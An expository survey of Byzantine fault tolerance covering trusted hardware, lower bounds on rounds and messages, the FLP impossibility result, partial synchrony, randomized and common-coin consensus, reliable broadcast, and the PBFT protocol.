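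Suppose a faulty replica tries to tell a second replica that a deposit came first and a third that a withdrawal did. If the counter assigns number 7 to the deposit message, the withdrawal message must have a higher number. The third replica is still waiting for number 7, so it detects the gap and doesn't accept the withdrawal message.

This reduces the number of replicas because it changes what a *quorum* has to guarantee. A quorum is a set of replicas large enough for its joint vote to settle a step. With 3*f* + 1 replicas and quorums of 2*f* + 1, any two quorums share at least one honest replica, which won't vote for conflicting proposals. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) points out that with 2*f* + 1 replicas and quorums of *f* + 1, two quorums may share only a faulty replica. The trusted counter prevents that replica from giving each quorum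 a different vote with the same number. MinBFT is a replication protocol built on such counters. According to *DuoBFT* (2020), it tolerates one fault with three replicas, while PBFT, a standard protocol without trusted hardware, needs four replicas and one more phase of communication.

The lower figure doesn't apply to every form of agreement. Ben-David and Nayak note that if only honest components' starting values count as valid results, more than 3*f* components are still necessary without synchrony. Suppose A starts with 1, B starts with 0, and C is silent. If C has crashed, A and B must agree without it. But C may be honest and slow, and A or B faulty. If B is faulty and C started with 1, the result must be 1. If A is faulty and C started with 0, the result must be 0. A and B can't tell these cases apart, and neither has equivocated. Replicated services avoid this problem because they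 only need to put clients' requests in a common order, and any valid request will do.

*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) proves that preventing equivocation isn't enough by itself. The components also need *transferable* proof of who sent a message, so that a component that has verified the sender can forward the message for others to verify. Digital signatures provide this. A message authentication code takes less computation, but it relies on a secret shared by two components and can't prove to anyone else which of them produced it.

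Their argument is easiest to follow with three components, A, B and C, and no limit on message delay. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) also uses this version. Let A be the sender. B must be able to accept A's message without hearing from C, because C may have crashed. If A then crashes, C must accept the message on B's word alone. When A's message to C is merely delayed, a faulty B can exploit this by telling C that A sent something else. C then accepts the wrong message, even though B has made only one claim and so hasn't equivocated.

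Signatures alone fail for a different reason. If A is faulty, it can sign different messages for B and C, and each of them must decide without waiting to hear from the other, because the other may have crashed.

With both properties, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates *f* crashes into one that tolerates *f* Byzantine faults, using the same number of components. Each message carries the sender's numbered history and the signed messages the sender received. The recipient reruns the sender's program on those inputs and checks that it produces the same output. This catches wrong computations as well as lies, but the recipient must trust inputs from outside the system. Clement and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning almost the whole system is impractical, and they suggest using checkpoints and reusing earlier checks. More recent systems, including *Recipe* (2025)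 and the network card described in *TNIC* (2025), use modern hardware to provide both properties faster.

All these designs assume that the trusted device never produces false output. *uBFT* (2022) assumes that its trusted part can fail only by crashing, and recommends keeping that part small and simple so that it has fewer bugs to exploit. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that a system with fewer than 3*f* + 1 replicas needs at least 2*f* + 1 of them to have a component that cannot fail in a Byzantine way, which means all three in a three-replica system. If an attacker can make one replica's counter issue the same number twice, that replica can again send conflicting votes to the other two. Four replicas without trusted hardware would survive the same attack. If all three counters are the same model, one design flaw could let an attacker break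 them all.

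## How many rounds and messages must agreement cost?

With or without signatures, the fastest protocols described so far take *f* + 1 rounds. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that she and Michael Fischer were reading Lamport's papers before he came to visit when they noticed that every algorithm took exactly *f* + 1 rounds. They tried to find a faster one and failed, then proved just before he arrived that none exists.

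### Why *f* rounds are too few

Their proof uses a *chain argument*. It starts with a run in which all components are honest and start with 1, so they must decide 1. It then changes the run in small steps. At each step, at least one honest component receives exactly the same messages as before, so it makes the same decision, and the other honest components must agree with it. If the chain ends at a run in which all components are honest and start with 0, the protocol decides 1 there too, although it should decide 0.

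The smallest case has three components, one possible crash and a protocol with a single round. Everyone starts with 1.

1. A crashes after sending its message to C but before sending one to B. C notices no difference and decides 1, so B must too.
2. A crashes a little earlier, and C gets no message either. B notices no difference and decides 1, so C must too.
3. A starts with 0. It sends nothing, so neither B nor C notices.
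4. A's message to C arrives after all. B notices no difference.
5. A's message to B arrives as well. C notices no difference.

Now nobody is faulty and A starts with 0, but all three still decide 1. Repeating the five steps for B and then for C leads to a run in which all three start with 0 and decide 1.

With a second round, B could tell C that A's message never came, so the proof needs a second faulty component to hide the change. The proof removes B's second-round messages one at a time, then removes A's message to B, then restores B's messages. Only the recipient of a last-round message can notice its loss, and no rounds remain in which to tell anyone. Each extra round requires one more faulty component to hide a change, so no protocol with *f* rounds can tolerate *f* faults.

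*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the full induction, which needs at least *f* + 2 components. With only *f* + 1, the components can tolerate *f* crashes in *f* rounds by repeatedly exchanging all the information they have. If all *f* crashes happen, only one component remains, so there can be no disagreement.

The faulty components in this proof only crash, so signatures don't help. A deterministic protocol designed for 333 faults needs 334 rounds in the worst case.

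### Stopping early when few components fail

A system built to tolerate 333 faults will usually have far fewer. Dolev, Reischuk and Strong proved in 1990 that when *k* faults actually occur, the worst case takes at least min(*k* + 2, *f* + 1) rounds. For *f* = 333, this bound is two rounds if nothing fails, seven if five components fail, and 334 if 332 or more do. One round isn't enough even when nothing fails, because a component can't tell whether the others received the same messages it did.

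Abraham and Dolev describe a protocol that meets this bound with 3*f* + 1 components and polynomial communication. Components exchange lists of other components they have caught misbehaving. If a component appears on *f* + 1 lists, at least one of those lists came from an honest component, so the others start ignoring the listed component.

If every component seems to behave correctly for a round, the protocol finishes soon afterwards. An adversary who wants to delay it must therefore keep using faulty components that the others will soon expose. His best option is to use up about one per round, because if many are exposed at once, a background check ends the protocol quickly. The earlier polynomial protocol by Garay and Moses could take *k* + 5 rounds.

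A component may have to keep sending messages after it has decided. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many Faults*, distinguish the round by which all honest components have decided from the round by which they can all stop sending messages. Some protocols that decide early require their components to keep sending messages for longer.

### Why the number of messages grows with *f*²

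Dolev and Reischuk proved in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* (1985) that deterministic broadcast needs at least on the order of *f*² messages in the worst case. The version below follows *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018).

A component that never receives a message must still decide on a value, and if it is deterministic, it always decides on the same one, its default. We choose a group of *f*/2 components, not including the sender, that all have the same default, say 1. We then compare two runs in which the sender's value is 0.

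In the first run, the whole group is faulty. Its members follow the protocol, except that they don't send messages to each other and each ignores the first *f*/2 messages it receives from outside. Everyone outside the group is honest and must decide 0. If the outsiders send the group fewer than (*f*/2)² messages, at least one member, *p*, receives fewer than *f*/2. It ignores them all and behaves as if it had received none.

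In the second run, *p* is honest. The outsiders that sent it messages in the first run are now faulty and withhold those messages, but they behave normally towards everyone else. There are fewer than *f*/2 of them, so even counting the rest of the group, which is also faulty, there are fewer than *f* faulty components in total. The honest outsiders receive the same messages as in the first run and decide 0. But *p* receives nothing and decides 1, so the protocol fails.

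For *f* = 333, (*f*/2)² is about 27,700 messages. Dolev–Strong broadcast can send about two million with 1,000 components, so the bound is not a close estimate of how many messages a protocol sends. It does show how the number grows. If *f* is a fixed share of *n*, doubling the size of the system roughly quadruples both figures.

The faulty components only drop messages, so signatures don't remove this bound either. Randomised protocols can use fewer messages unless the adversary can see a message leave, corrupt its sender and delete the message before it arrives. Abraham and colleagues prove that the expected number of messages against such an adversary is still of order *f*².

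### Easier agreement problems don't avoid the cost

The 1985 argument covers broadcast, but a designer might need only something weaker. In *weak consensus*, the components have to choose a particular value only if all are honest and all propose it. Otherwise they can choose either value, as long as the honest ones agree.

The old argument doesn't work for this problem because both of its runs contain faults that components might detect. A protocol could make components decide 1 whenever they see any sign of a fault. The isolated component would then decide 1, but the other components might decide 1 too.

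*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that does work. It takes two groups, B and C, with *f*/4 components each, and calls the remaining components A. A group is *isolated* from some round if its members ignore all outside messages from then on. If A sends fewer than *f*²/32 messages, most members of an isolated group must still decide the same value as A. Otherwise, there would be another run in which one of those members is honest and disagrees with an honest component in A.

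Suppose everyone proposes 0. If both groups are isolated from the start, A must decide some default value whatever the groups propose. Say it is 1. If nobody is ever isolated, A must decide 0. So for some round *R*, A decides 1 if both groups are isolated from round *R*, but 0 if both are isolated from round *R* + 1.

Now suppose C is isolated from round *R* and B from round *R* + 1. C stops listening before B's behaviour could reveal the difference, so most of C decides 1. B stops listening before it could learn that C was isolated earlier, so most of B decides 0, and A can't agree with both.

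Civit and colleagues then show that a solution to any non-trivial solvable agreement problem also gives a solution to weak consensus, without extra messages. A problem is trivial if some value is always acceptable, so everyone can choose it without communicating. The result therefore covers blockchain protocols that may choose any correctly signed transaction. The constant is small, so *f*²/32 is only about 3,500 messages for *f* = 333, but the minimum still grows with the square of *f*.

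### What the messages pay for

An agreement protocol must settle on an outcome and then communicate it to every component. Lewis-Pye separates what these two tasks require. A run becomes *univalent* when only one outcome is still possible, even if no component has yet determined which.

He shows that almost all of the quadratic number of messages comes from spreading the result. Just guaranteeing that every honest component receives at least one message takes on the order of *n* + *f*² messages, whatever they contain. The proof is nearly the same as Dolev and Reischuk's. If only a few components send messages to a component *p*, they may all be faulty and stay silent, so *p* receives nothing.

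Reaching univalency takes much less communication. Lewis-Pye starts from recursive phase king, but has each component consult a fixed number of others instead of all of them. Some honest components will get an unrepresentative sample and end up with the wrong value. A counting argument proves that there is a fixed pattern of samples for which this happens to fewer than a chosen fraction ε of all components, whichever components are faulty. It doesn't give a practical way to find such a pattern. The protocol sends on the order of *n* log *n* bits and requires *f* to be below *n*(1/3 − ε).

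Suppose there are 1,000 components, 283 of them faulty, and ε is 0.05. At most 49 honest components end up with the wrong value, so at least 668 have the right one. If every component then sends its value to every other, a majority vote corrects the 49. This exchange takes 999,000 messages, which makes the total number of messages quadratic in the number of components. A system that can tolerate a few honest components with the wrong answer could skip this exchange.

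With signatures, the number of messages needed to reach univalency falls to the order of *f* log *f*. At that point the honest components together hold enough signed messages to determine the result, though no single component might hold enough alone.

### Many signatures in one message

Dolev and Reischuk also proved that a signed broadcast protocol needs on the order of *nf* signatures, even in a run without faults. Their proof compares the two fault-free runs in which the sender sends 0 and 1. If some component exchanges signatures with at most *f* others across both runs, those others could all be faulty. They could then behave toward this component as in the run for 1, with valid signatures, and toward everyone else as in the run for 0. The component would decide 1 while the other correct components decide 0, so every component must exchange signatures with more than *f* others across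 the two runs.

Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman (2022), in *Make Every Word Count*, point out that this bound on signatures once seemed to put the same minimum on total communication. *Threshold signatures* removed that obstacle by letting a component combine a set number of signatures on the same message into one signature of ordinary length. Suppose a leader has signed votes from 667 of 1,000 components and must prove this to the other 999. Forwarding every vote means sending 666,333 signatures, but with threshold signatures the leader sends only 999. The bound still holds because each of those 999 represents 667 individual signatures.

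A message count doesn't show how much data the messages contain. Dolev–Strong sends on the order of *n*² messages, but their chains of signatures can bring the total data to the order of *n*³. Momose and Ren reduced this to the order of *n*² for any *f* below *n*/2 in *Optimal Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (2020). Their protocol needs a trusted setup for the threshold keys. Their second protocol works with ordinary signatures but tolerates slightly fewer faults.

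### Paying only for the faults that occur

The number of messages can also depend on *k*, the actual number of faults. The minimum is then on the order of *n* + *fk*, a result that Constantinescu and colleagues credit to Spiegelman.

Cohen and colleagues gave a broadcast protocol that uses on the order of *n*(*k* + 1) words, where a word holds a fixed number of values and signatures. After the sender sends its value, the components take turns as leader. A leader that already has a valid value stays silent. A leader without one asks the others for help. If that leader is honest, everyone has a valid value by the end of its turn, so later honest leaders stay silent. The components therefore send messages in at most *k* + 1 turns. They then run an agreement protocol that also uses on the order of *n*(*k* + 1) words. Elsheimy and colleagues found an error in an earlier version of that agreement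 protocol, and Cohen and colleagues have since corrected the error.

Silent turns still take time, though, so this protocol needs on the order of *n* rounds even if nothing fails. Constantinescu and colleagues were the first to make both rounds and messages scale with the number of actual faults, *k*, while tolerating any *f* below *n*/2. Their protocol for yes-or-no decisions uses on the order of *n*(*k* + 1) messages and *k* + 1 rounds.

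They also give a protocol for systems in which *f* is much smaller than *n*. It assigns components to overlapping committees so that, if up to *f* components are corrupted, at most a fixed multiple of *f* components are cut off from every fully honest committee. Apart from logarithmic factors, the protocol's communication matches the minimum of *n* + *fk*. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that designers should choose the absolute number of faults to tolerate, because 3,001 components that tolerate 1,000 faults may be easier to defeat than 10,000 that tolerate 2,000. This argument is reasonable if an attacker has to spend resources on each break-in, but less convincing if components fail at a steady rate, since a larger system will then have more faults.

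*Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (Dufay, Paramonov and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends this approach to long values, such as large files. Each component first sends a short fingerprint of its value to members of a smaller group. The group can then choose a value only if the number of components lacking it is at most on the order of *f*, and only those components need a full copy.

These savings require a limit on message delay. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that without one, agreement takes on the order of *n* + *f*² messages in expectation, even when nothing fails.

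The table compares the bounds for synchronous systems with what the best protocols achieve. "Order" means that constant factors are omitted, and the last column also omits the length of cryptographic keys.

| At least | Assumptions | Best known protocol |
|---|---|---|
| *f* + 1 rounds | Deterministic; *n* ≥ *f* + 2; crashes are enough | Dolev–Strong (broadcast, with signatures) and Garay and Moses (agreement, without them) match it exactly |
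| min(*k* + 2, *f* + 1) rounds | Same, with *k* actual faults | Abraham and Dolev match it exactly with *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 |
| Order *n* + *f*² messages | Deterministic; dropped messages are enough | Order *n*² bits: recursive phase king for *f* < *n*/3; Momose and Ren for *f* < *n*/2 with threshold signatures |
| Order *nf* signatures | Signed broadcast, even without faults | Cohen and colleagues pack them into order *n*(*k* + 1) words for *n* = 2*f* + 1 |
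| Order *n* + *fk* messages | Deterministic, with *k* actual faults | Constantinescu and colleagues match it up to logarithmic factors for *f* < *n*/2 |
| Order *n* + *fL* + *fk* bits | Same, for a value of *L* bits | Dufay and colleagues match it up to logarithmic factors for *f* < *n*/2 |
| Order *f* messages to reach univalency | Deterministic; crashes are enough | Lewis-Pye needs order *f* log *f* bits with signatures, for *f* < *n*(1/3 − ε) |

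## Can components agree when messages may be arbitrarily late?

Phase king and Dolev–Strong both rely on deadlines. In an asynchronous system, no deadline is late enough, because a message that has not arrived may still be on its way.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that when messages may be arbitrarily late, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one component may crash. Their other assumptions make agreement easier. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, a component can send to all the others in a single step, and at most one component fails, only by stopping. They require only that some component decides, that no two decide differently, and that both 0 and 1 are possible results. But the components have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash.

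### How a scheduler prevents a decision

The proof uses a hypothetical scheduler that chooses which message arrives next. The system's state consists of every component's memory and all messages in transit. A state is *bivalent* if both outcomes are still possible. The scheduler's task is to keep the system bivalent forever.

The proof needs a bivalent starting state, one from which either outcome is still possible. Suppose there were none, so that the starting values always determined the outcome. With three components, we can change the starting values one at a time, from 000 to 001, 011 and 111. The outcome is 0 for the first state and 1 for the last, so it must change between two neighbours, say 001 and 011. These differ only in the second component's value. If that component crashes before it sends anything, the other two can't tell which of the two states they started in, so they decide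 the same value in both. This contradicts the assumption that the starting values determine the outcome, so some starting state must be bivalent.

The scheduler also has to deliver every message eventually. The proof shows that whenever the system is in a bivalent state and a message *m* is waiting for component *p*, the scheduler can deliver *m* and still leave the system bivalent, though it may have to deliver some other messages first.

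Suppose it couldn't. Then delivering *m* would always settle the outcome, as 0 at some points and as 1 at others. So there would be two points, one step apart, where delivering *m* settles the outcome as 0 at the first and as 1 at the second. Let *q* be the component that takes the step between them.

- If *q* is not *p*, the order of the two steps makes no difference, because neither component sees what the other did. Delivering *m* first leads to 0 and delivering it second leads to 1, yet the system ends up in the same state.
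- If *q* is *p*, suppose *p* falls silent before either step. The others must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But *p* may only be slow. When it resumes, it can receive *m* at once, which leads to 0, or take its other step first, which leads to 1. Both can't be right, because the others have already decided.

The scheduler can therefore take the components in turn, each time delivering whatever other messages it needs to keep the outcome open before it delivers that component's oldest message. Every message arrives and every component keeps running without a crash, but none ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because it forces the other components to be ready to decide without *p*.

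### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out guaranteed termination but not safety. A protocol can still ensure that no two honest components ever decide differently, however late the messages are. The theorem also does not imply that endless indecision is likely, since the scheduler has to choose the right message at every step to prevent a decision. Ordinary network delays are unlikely to prevent one for long, though an attacker who controls the network might.

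Fischer and colleagues said that such problems might still have practical solutions. They also gave an asynchronous protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of components are alive at the start and none dies later, so the difficulty comes from crashes during the run.

Designers have mostly worked around the theorem by assuming something about timing or by letting components make random choices. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey, also lists failure detectors, which report components that seem to have crashed, and stronger synchronisation mechanisms.

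### Waiting for the network to settle

Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that agreement needs both a limit on message delay and a limit on how much faster one processor can run than another. If either limit is missing, a single crash can again prevent a decision.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, showed that partial synchrony is enough for agreement. The limits on message delay may hold only after some unknown *stabilisation time*, or they may always hold but be unknown to the designer. In practice, the network only has to meet the limits for long enough for the protocol to finish.

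A protocol for this setting has to be safe even while delays are unlimited. If an outage could cause conflicting decisions, they would occur after some finite time, and the network might not settle until after that.

Their protocol for signed messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 components, which take turns as leader. Each turn has four rounds:

1. Every component sends the leader a signed list of the values it can accept.
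2. If at least *n* − *f* lists contain the same value, the leader proposes that value to everyone and attaches those lists as proof.
3. A component that receives a valid proposal *locks* the value and acknowledges it. The leader decides if it gets at least 2*f* + 1 acknowledgements.
4. The components exchange their locks. A component drops its lock if it sees a valid lock on a different value from the same turn or a later one.

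A component with a lock can't accept any other value. When an honest leader decides, at least *f* + 1 of the components that acknowledged its proposal are honest. At most *n* − *f* − 1 components could then list a different value in later turns, one too few for a new proposal. Late messages can waste a leader's turn but can't cause conflicting decisions. After the network settles, all honest components decide within 4(*n* + 1) rounds, or 20 rounds for four components.

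DISC (2007), a distributed-computing conference, announced that this paper had won the Dijkstra Prize and credited it with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

### Why signatures no longer reduce the number of components

In a synchronous system, signatures let agreement work with 2*f* + 1 components. Dwork and colleagues prove that under partial synchrony it takes 3*f* + 1, with or without signatures. Suppose a protocol worked with only 3*f*. Divide the components into three groups, P, Q and R, with at most *f* in each, and consider three runs:

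- R has crashed, and P and Q start with 0. They must decide 0 without hearing from R. Say this takes less than a minute.
- P has crashed, and Q and R start with 1. They must decide 1, again in less than a minute.
- P starts with 0, R starts with 1, and Q is faulty. Messages between P and R take more than a minute. Q behaves towards P as in the first run and towards R as in the second. P therefore decides 0 and R decides 1.

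Q doesn't have to forge anything. It signs two conflicting accounts of its own behaviour, and passes on to each side only genuine messages from that side. In a synchronous system, P and R would compare Q's signed accounts before deciding. Here they can't wait for each other, because each has to allow for the other having crashed.

A similar argument shows that agreement requires 2*f* + 1 components even if faulty components can only crash. With only 2*f*, the network could split them into two halves, and each half would have to decide without the other. The table gives the smallest number of components that can reach agreement under each assumption.

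| Faults | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous, with randomness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crashes | *f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | 2*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |

### Breaking the deadlock with coin tosses

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, assumed nothing about timing but let the components act at random. His protocol for Byzantine faults needs more than 5*f* components and repeats three steps:

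1. Each component sends its current value to everyone and waits for *n* − *f* values.
2. If more than (*n* + *f*)/2 of them are the same value *v*, it sends everyone a proposal for *v*. Otherwise it sends a message without a proposal. It then waits for *n* − *f* of these second messages.
3. If more than (*n* + *f*)/2 of them propose *v*, it decides *v*. If at least *f* + 1 do, it adopts *v* as its current value. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin to choose its next value.

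As in phase king, two honest components can't propose different values in the same round. Any *f* + 1 proposals include at least one from an honest component, so all honest components that adopt a value in that round adopt the same one.

The protocol needs more than 5*f* components because, if one component decides *v*, all the others have to adopt *v* in the same round. With six components, one of them faulty, a component that decides *v* has seen at least four proposals for *v*, at least three of them from honest components. Any other component waits for five of the six messages, so it receives at least two of those three, which is enough to adopt *v*. All the components then decide *v* in the next round.

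If no component sees enough proposals, they all toss coins. The coins could keep failing to match forever, but the probability of that is zero, so the protocol terminates with probability 1. This is weaker than guaranteed termination, which the 1985 theorem rules out.

Agreement can still take a very long time. When *f* is as large as the protocol allows, a hostile scheduler can prevent a decision until all the honest components hold the same value. Ten fair coins all match with probability 1 in 512. For fifty coins, the probability is about 1 in 5.6 × 10¹⁴, so at a thousand rounds a second the components would wait about 18,000 years on average.

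The wait is much shorter when few components are faulty. Ben-Or proved that when *f* is at most of order √*n*, the expected number of synchronous rounds doesn't grow with *n*. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (Dufoulon and Pandurangan, 2025) uses the same effect. Each component tosses a coin and sends the result to everyone, and they all take the majority.

With 10,000 components, the numbers of heads and tails differ by more than 100 in about 31% of rounds. An attacker who corrupts 50 components after seeing their tosses can't change the result in those rounds, because he can change the difference by at most 100. But an attacker who corrupts 1,000 can change the difference by 2,000, which is enough to overturn almost any majority.

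### Sharing one coin

Rabin's protocol, also from 1983, uses a *common coin*, a random bit that all components see. Dufoulon and Pandurangan note that it assumes a trusted dealer who supplies the coins. In a protocol like Ben-Or's, the exchange of proposals can ensure that honest components adopt at most one value, *v*. Those that don't adopt *v* take the value of the coin, which is *v* half the time, so two tosses are enough on average, however many components there are.

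The coin must stay secret until the messages have fixed *v*. If an attacker knew early that the coin would show 1, he could arrange the messages so that some honest components adopted 0, and he could do the same in every round.

Threshold signatures can replace the dealer's supply of coins. Each component holds a share of a signing key. To toss coin number 7, each one signs the text "coin 7" with its share and sends this partial signature to everyone. Any *f* + 1 partial signatures combine into a full one, and the coin is a bit computed from the full signature. The *f* faulty components can't compute the coin until an honest component has sent its partial signature. The signature scheme must allow only one valid signature on each text, so that everyone gets the same bit whichever partial signatures they combine.

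Once the keys are in place, tossing such a coin takes one message delay and on the order of *n*² messages. *Signature-Free Asynchronous Binary Byzantine Consensus*, by Mostéfaoui, Moumen and Raynal, presents an agreement protocol that uses a common coin and needs no signatures outside the coin. The protocol tolerates any *f* below *n*/3, uses on the order of *n*² messages, and finishes in constant expected time.

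Distributing the keys takes trust or preparation. *Subcubic Coin Tossing in Asynchrony without PKI* (Mizrahi and Wattenhofer, 2026) compares coins that do without public keys. The components have private channels instead, and the attacker can corrupt components during the protocol. Earlier coins for *f* below *n*/3 needed on the order of *n*³ messages' worth of data. The paper reduces this to about *n*^(7/3) for *f* slightly below *n*/3 by having small groups of components toss coins among themselves and taking the majority of the groups' results. The coin can fail to give everyone the same bit, with a probability that designers can set to any small constant.

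### Reliable broadcast

Ben-Or's protocol tolerates faults in fewer than a fifth of the components. Bracha raised this to just under a third, the maximum, by restricting what faulty components can do. His main tool was *reliable broadcast*. The sender sends its value to everyone, and the components then follow three rules:

1. On receiving a first value from the sender, send everyone an "echo" of it.
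2. On receiving more than (*n* + *f*)/2 echoes of a value, or *f* + 1 "ready" messages for it, send everyone a "ready" message for it.
3. On receiving 2*f* + 1 "ready" messages for a value, accept it.

Two values can't both get enough echoes, because each would need echoes from most of the honest components, and an honest component echoes only one value. If one honest component accepts a value, at least *f* + 1 of the "ready" messages it received came from honest components. These messages eventually reach everyone, so every honest component also sends "ready", and they all accept the value.

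In reliable broadcast, a faulty sender may leave the honest components waiting for ever. In *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection*, Huang, Pettie and Zhu (2022) state that if the sender is faulty, either all honest components accept the same value or none accepts anything. Because reliable broadcast doesn't guarantee a result in every case, it can be deterministic despite the 1985 theorem.

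Bracha added a rule that a component acts on a message only after it has accepted other messages that would have led an honest sender to send it. Huang and colleagues explain that a corrupted component then has to follow the protocol, except that the attacker chooses the results of its coin tosses. The attacker can also still delay messages. With private coins, Bracha's protocol takes exponential time when *f* is a fixed share of *n*.

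### Attackers who can see everything

A common coin relies on a secret the attacker doesn't know. Feldman and Micali showed that the components can keep this secret without cryptography if every pair of them has a private line. Each component divides a random number into pieces, any *f* of which reveal nothing about it, and gives one piece to each of the others. The components combine the pieces only when it is too late for the attacker to respond. This gives agreement in a constant expected number of synchronous rounds for any *f* below *n*/3.

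The *full-information* model also removes the private lines. The attacker sees every message and every component's memory, and has unlimited computing power. He sees the current coin tosses before he chooses which components to corrupt, but he can't predict future ones.

In 1998, Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or proved that agreement against such an attacker takes at least on the order of *f*/√(*n* log *n*) expected rounds, even if messages arrive on time and he can only crash components. In each round he can bias the combined effect of the coins by crashing on the order of √(*n* log *n*) components, and he can repeat this until he has crashed all *f*. The bound is tight when components can fail only by crashing.

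A Byzantine component is more useful to the attacker than a crashed one, because he can go on using it in every later round. Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, uses this to raise the bound to the order of *f*²/(*n* log *n*). His argument has three steps:

1. For any fixed results of the coin tosses, the protocol is deterministic, so some schedule with at most *R* crashes prevents it from finishing in *R* rounds.
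2. There are at most *n*^(*cR*) combinations of schedule and starting values to consider, for some constant *c*. At least one combination must therefore delay the protocol with probability *n*^(−*cR*) or more.
3. An attacker can force any event of probability *p* by corrupting on the order of √(*n* log(1/*p*)) components. For this delay, that is on the order of √(*nR* log *n*), which he can afford as long as *R* is at most of order *f*²/(*n* log *n*).

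If *f* is a fixed share of *n*, the new bound is of order *n*/log *n*. Chor and Coan's 1985 protocol already achieves this, so against a full-information attacker, randomness can save only a logarithmic factor over the *f* + 1 rounds that a deterministic protocol needs. Randomness saves more when faults are rarer. For *f* = *n*^0.75, Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol takes on the order of √*n* log *n* rounds.

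Efron discloses that a language model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, wrote the first draft of the lemma behind the third step, after he gave it the earlier papers and proposed the approach. He takes full responsibility for the proof. The proof dates only from July 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

Asynchrony makes the full-information problem even harder. King and Saia found the first polynomial-time protocols for this asynchronous version. To spoil the coin, an attacker must repeatedly choose tosses that cancel the honest majority, which over many rounds leaves statistical evidence that lets the components identify suspects and ignore them. The tests in *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience* (2022) flag components whose tosses deviate too far from chance and pairs whose tosses are too closely correlated.

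King and Saia's protocols tolerate few faults. One works for *f* below *n*/400 but requires each component to do exponential computation. The other needs only polynomial computation but takes more than 870 million components to tolerate a single fault. The two statistical tests raised the limit on *f* to *n*/4.

Huang and colleagues then raised the limit on corrupt components to *n*/3. At this limit, a component can wait for only 2*f* + 1 others, and *f* of those may be corrupt, so the honest ones may have a majority of only one. The protocol gradually reduces the weight of suspicious components' coin tosses. Some honest components lose weight too, but the corrupt ones lose it at nearly the same rate or faster, so the honest components keep their majority until the corrupt ones have no influence.

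Apart from logarithmic factors, this protocol takes on the order of *n*⁴ message delays if *f* is a fixed fraction below *n*/3, and *n*¹² if *n* = 3*f* + 1. For 100 components, *n*¹² is 10²⁴, so the result matters for theory rather than practice. The best lower bound, from Attiya and Censor in 2008, is only of order *n*, and nobody knows how much faster an asynchronous protocol could be.

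## How do practical Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols work?

Most working systems use state machine replication and assume partial synchrony. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented PBFT, which many later designs build on.

### One request through PBFT

PBFT uses 3*f* + 1 replicas, so four replicas tolerate one fault. Number them 0 to 3. Replica 0 is the *primary*, which proposes the order of requests, and the others are *backups*. A *view* is the period in which one particular replica is primary. Suppose a client wants to withdraw 80 from an account:

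1. Request. The client signs the request and sends it to the primary.
2. Pre-prepare. The primary gives the request the next free number, say 7, and sends this proposal to the backups. A backup rejects it if it has already accepted a different request as number 7 in this view.
3. Prepare. Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica is *prepared* once it has the proposal and matching messages from two backups, counting itself.
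4. Commit. Each prepared replica tells all the others. A replica that has three of these messages, counting its own, carries out the withdrawal as soon as it has finished requests 1 to 6.
5. Reply. Each replica sends its result to the client, which accepts a result once two replicas have reported it.

A replica can't wait for messages from all four replicas, because one may have crashed, so three must be enough. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two replicas, and at most one of those is faulty. As in phase king, the same holds for any *f*, because two quorums of 2*f* + 1 out of 3*f* + 1 share at least *f* + 1 replicas. Two different requests therefore can't both get a quorum as number 7 in the same view.

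Smaller quorums fail even when nobody contests the order of operations. MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 22* (2024) gives an example with three replicas, one of them faulty, and a client that waits for two replies. A teacher changes a grade from A to B, but the change reaches only the faulty replica and one honest replica. When someone later reads the grade, the honest replica that missed the change returns A. The faulty replica also returns A, so the reader accepts the old grade.

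The prepare phase fixes the order within one view, but not across a change of primary. Suppose replicas carried out each request as soon as it was prepared. Replica 2 gets the messages it needs and makes the withdrawal, but the network delays the messages the other replicas need until they time out and move to replace the primary. Replica 1 takes over and receives messages from replicas 0 and 3. None of the three has a record that replica 2 was prepared, so replica 1 may give number 7 to another request.

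With the commit phase, replica 2 waits for three commit messages before it acts. At least two of them come from honest replicas that can prove they were prepared. The new primary collects messages from three of the four replicas, including itself, so at least one of those two honest replicas reports the withdrawal.

### Replacing the primary

A client that gets no answer sends its request to all the replicas. Each backup then starts a timer. If a backup hasn't carried out the request when its timer expires, it sends a view-change message to request a new view. The message lists every recent request for which the backup was prepared, with the signed messages that prove it. The next replica in a fixed rotation becomes the primary, so there can be at most *f* faulty primaries in a row.

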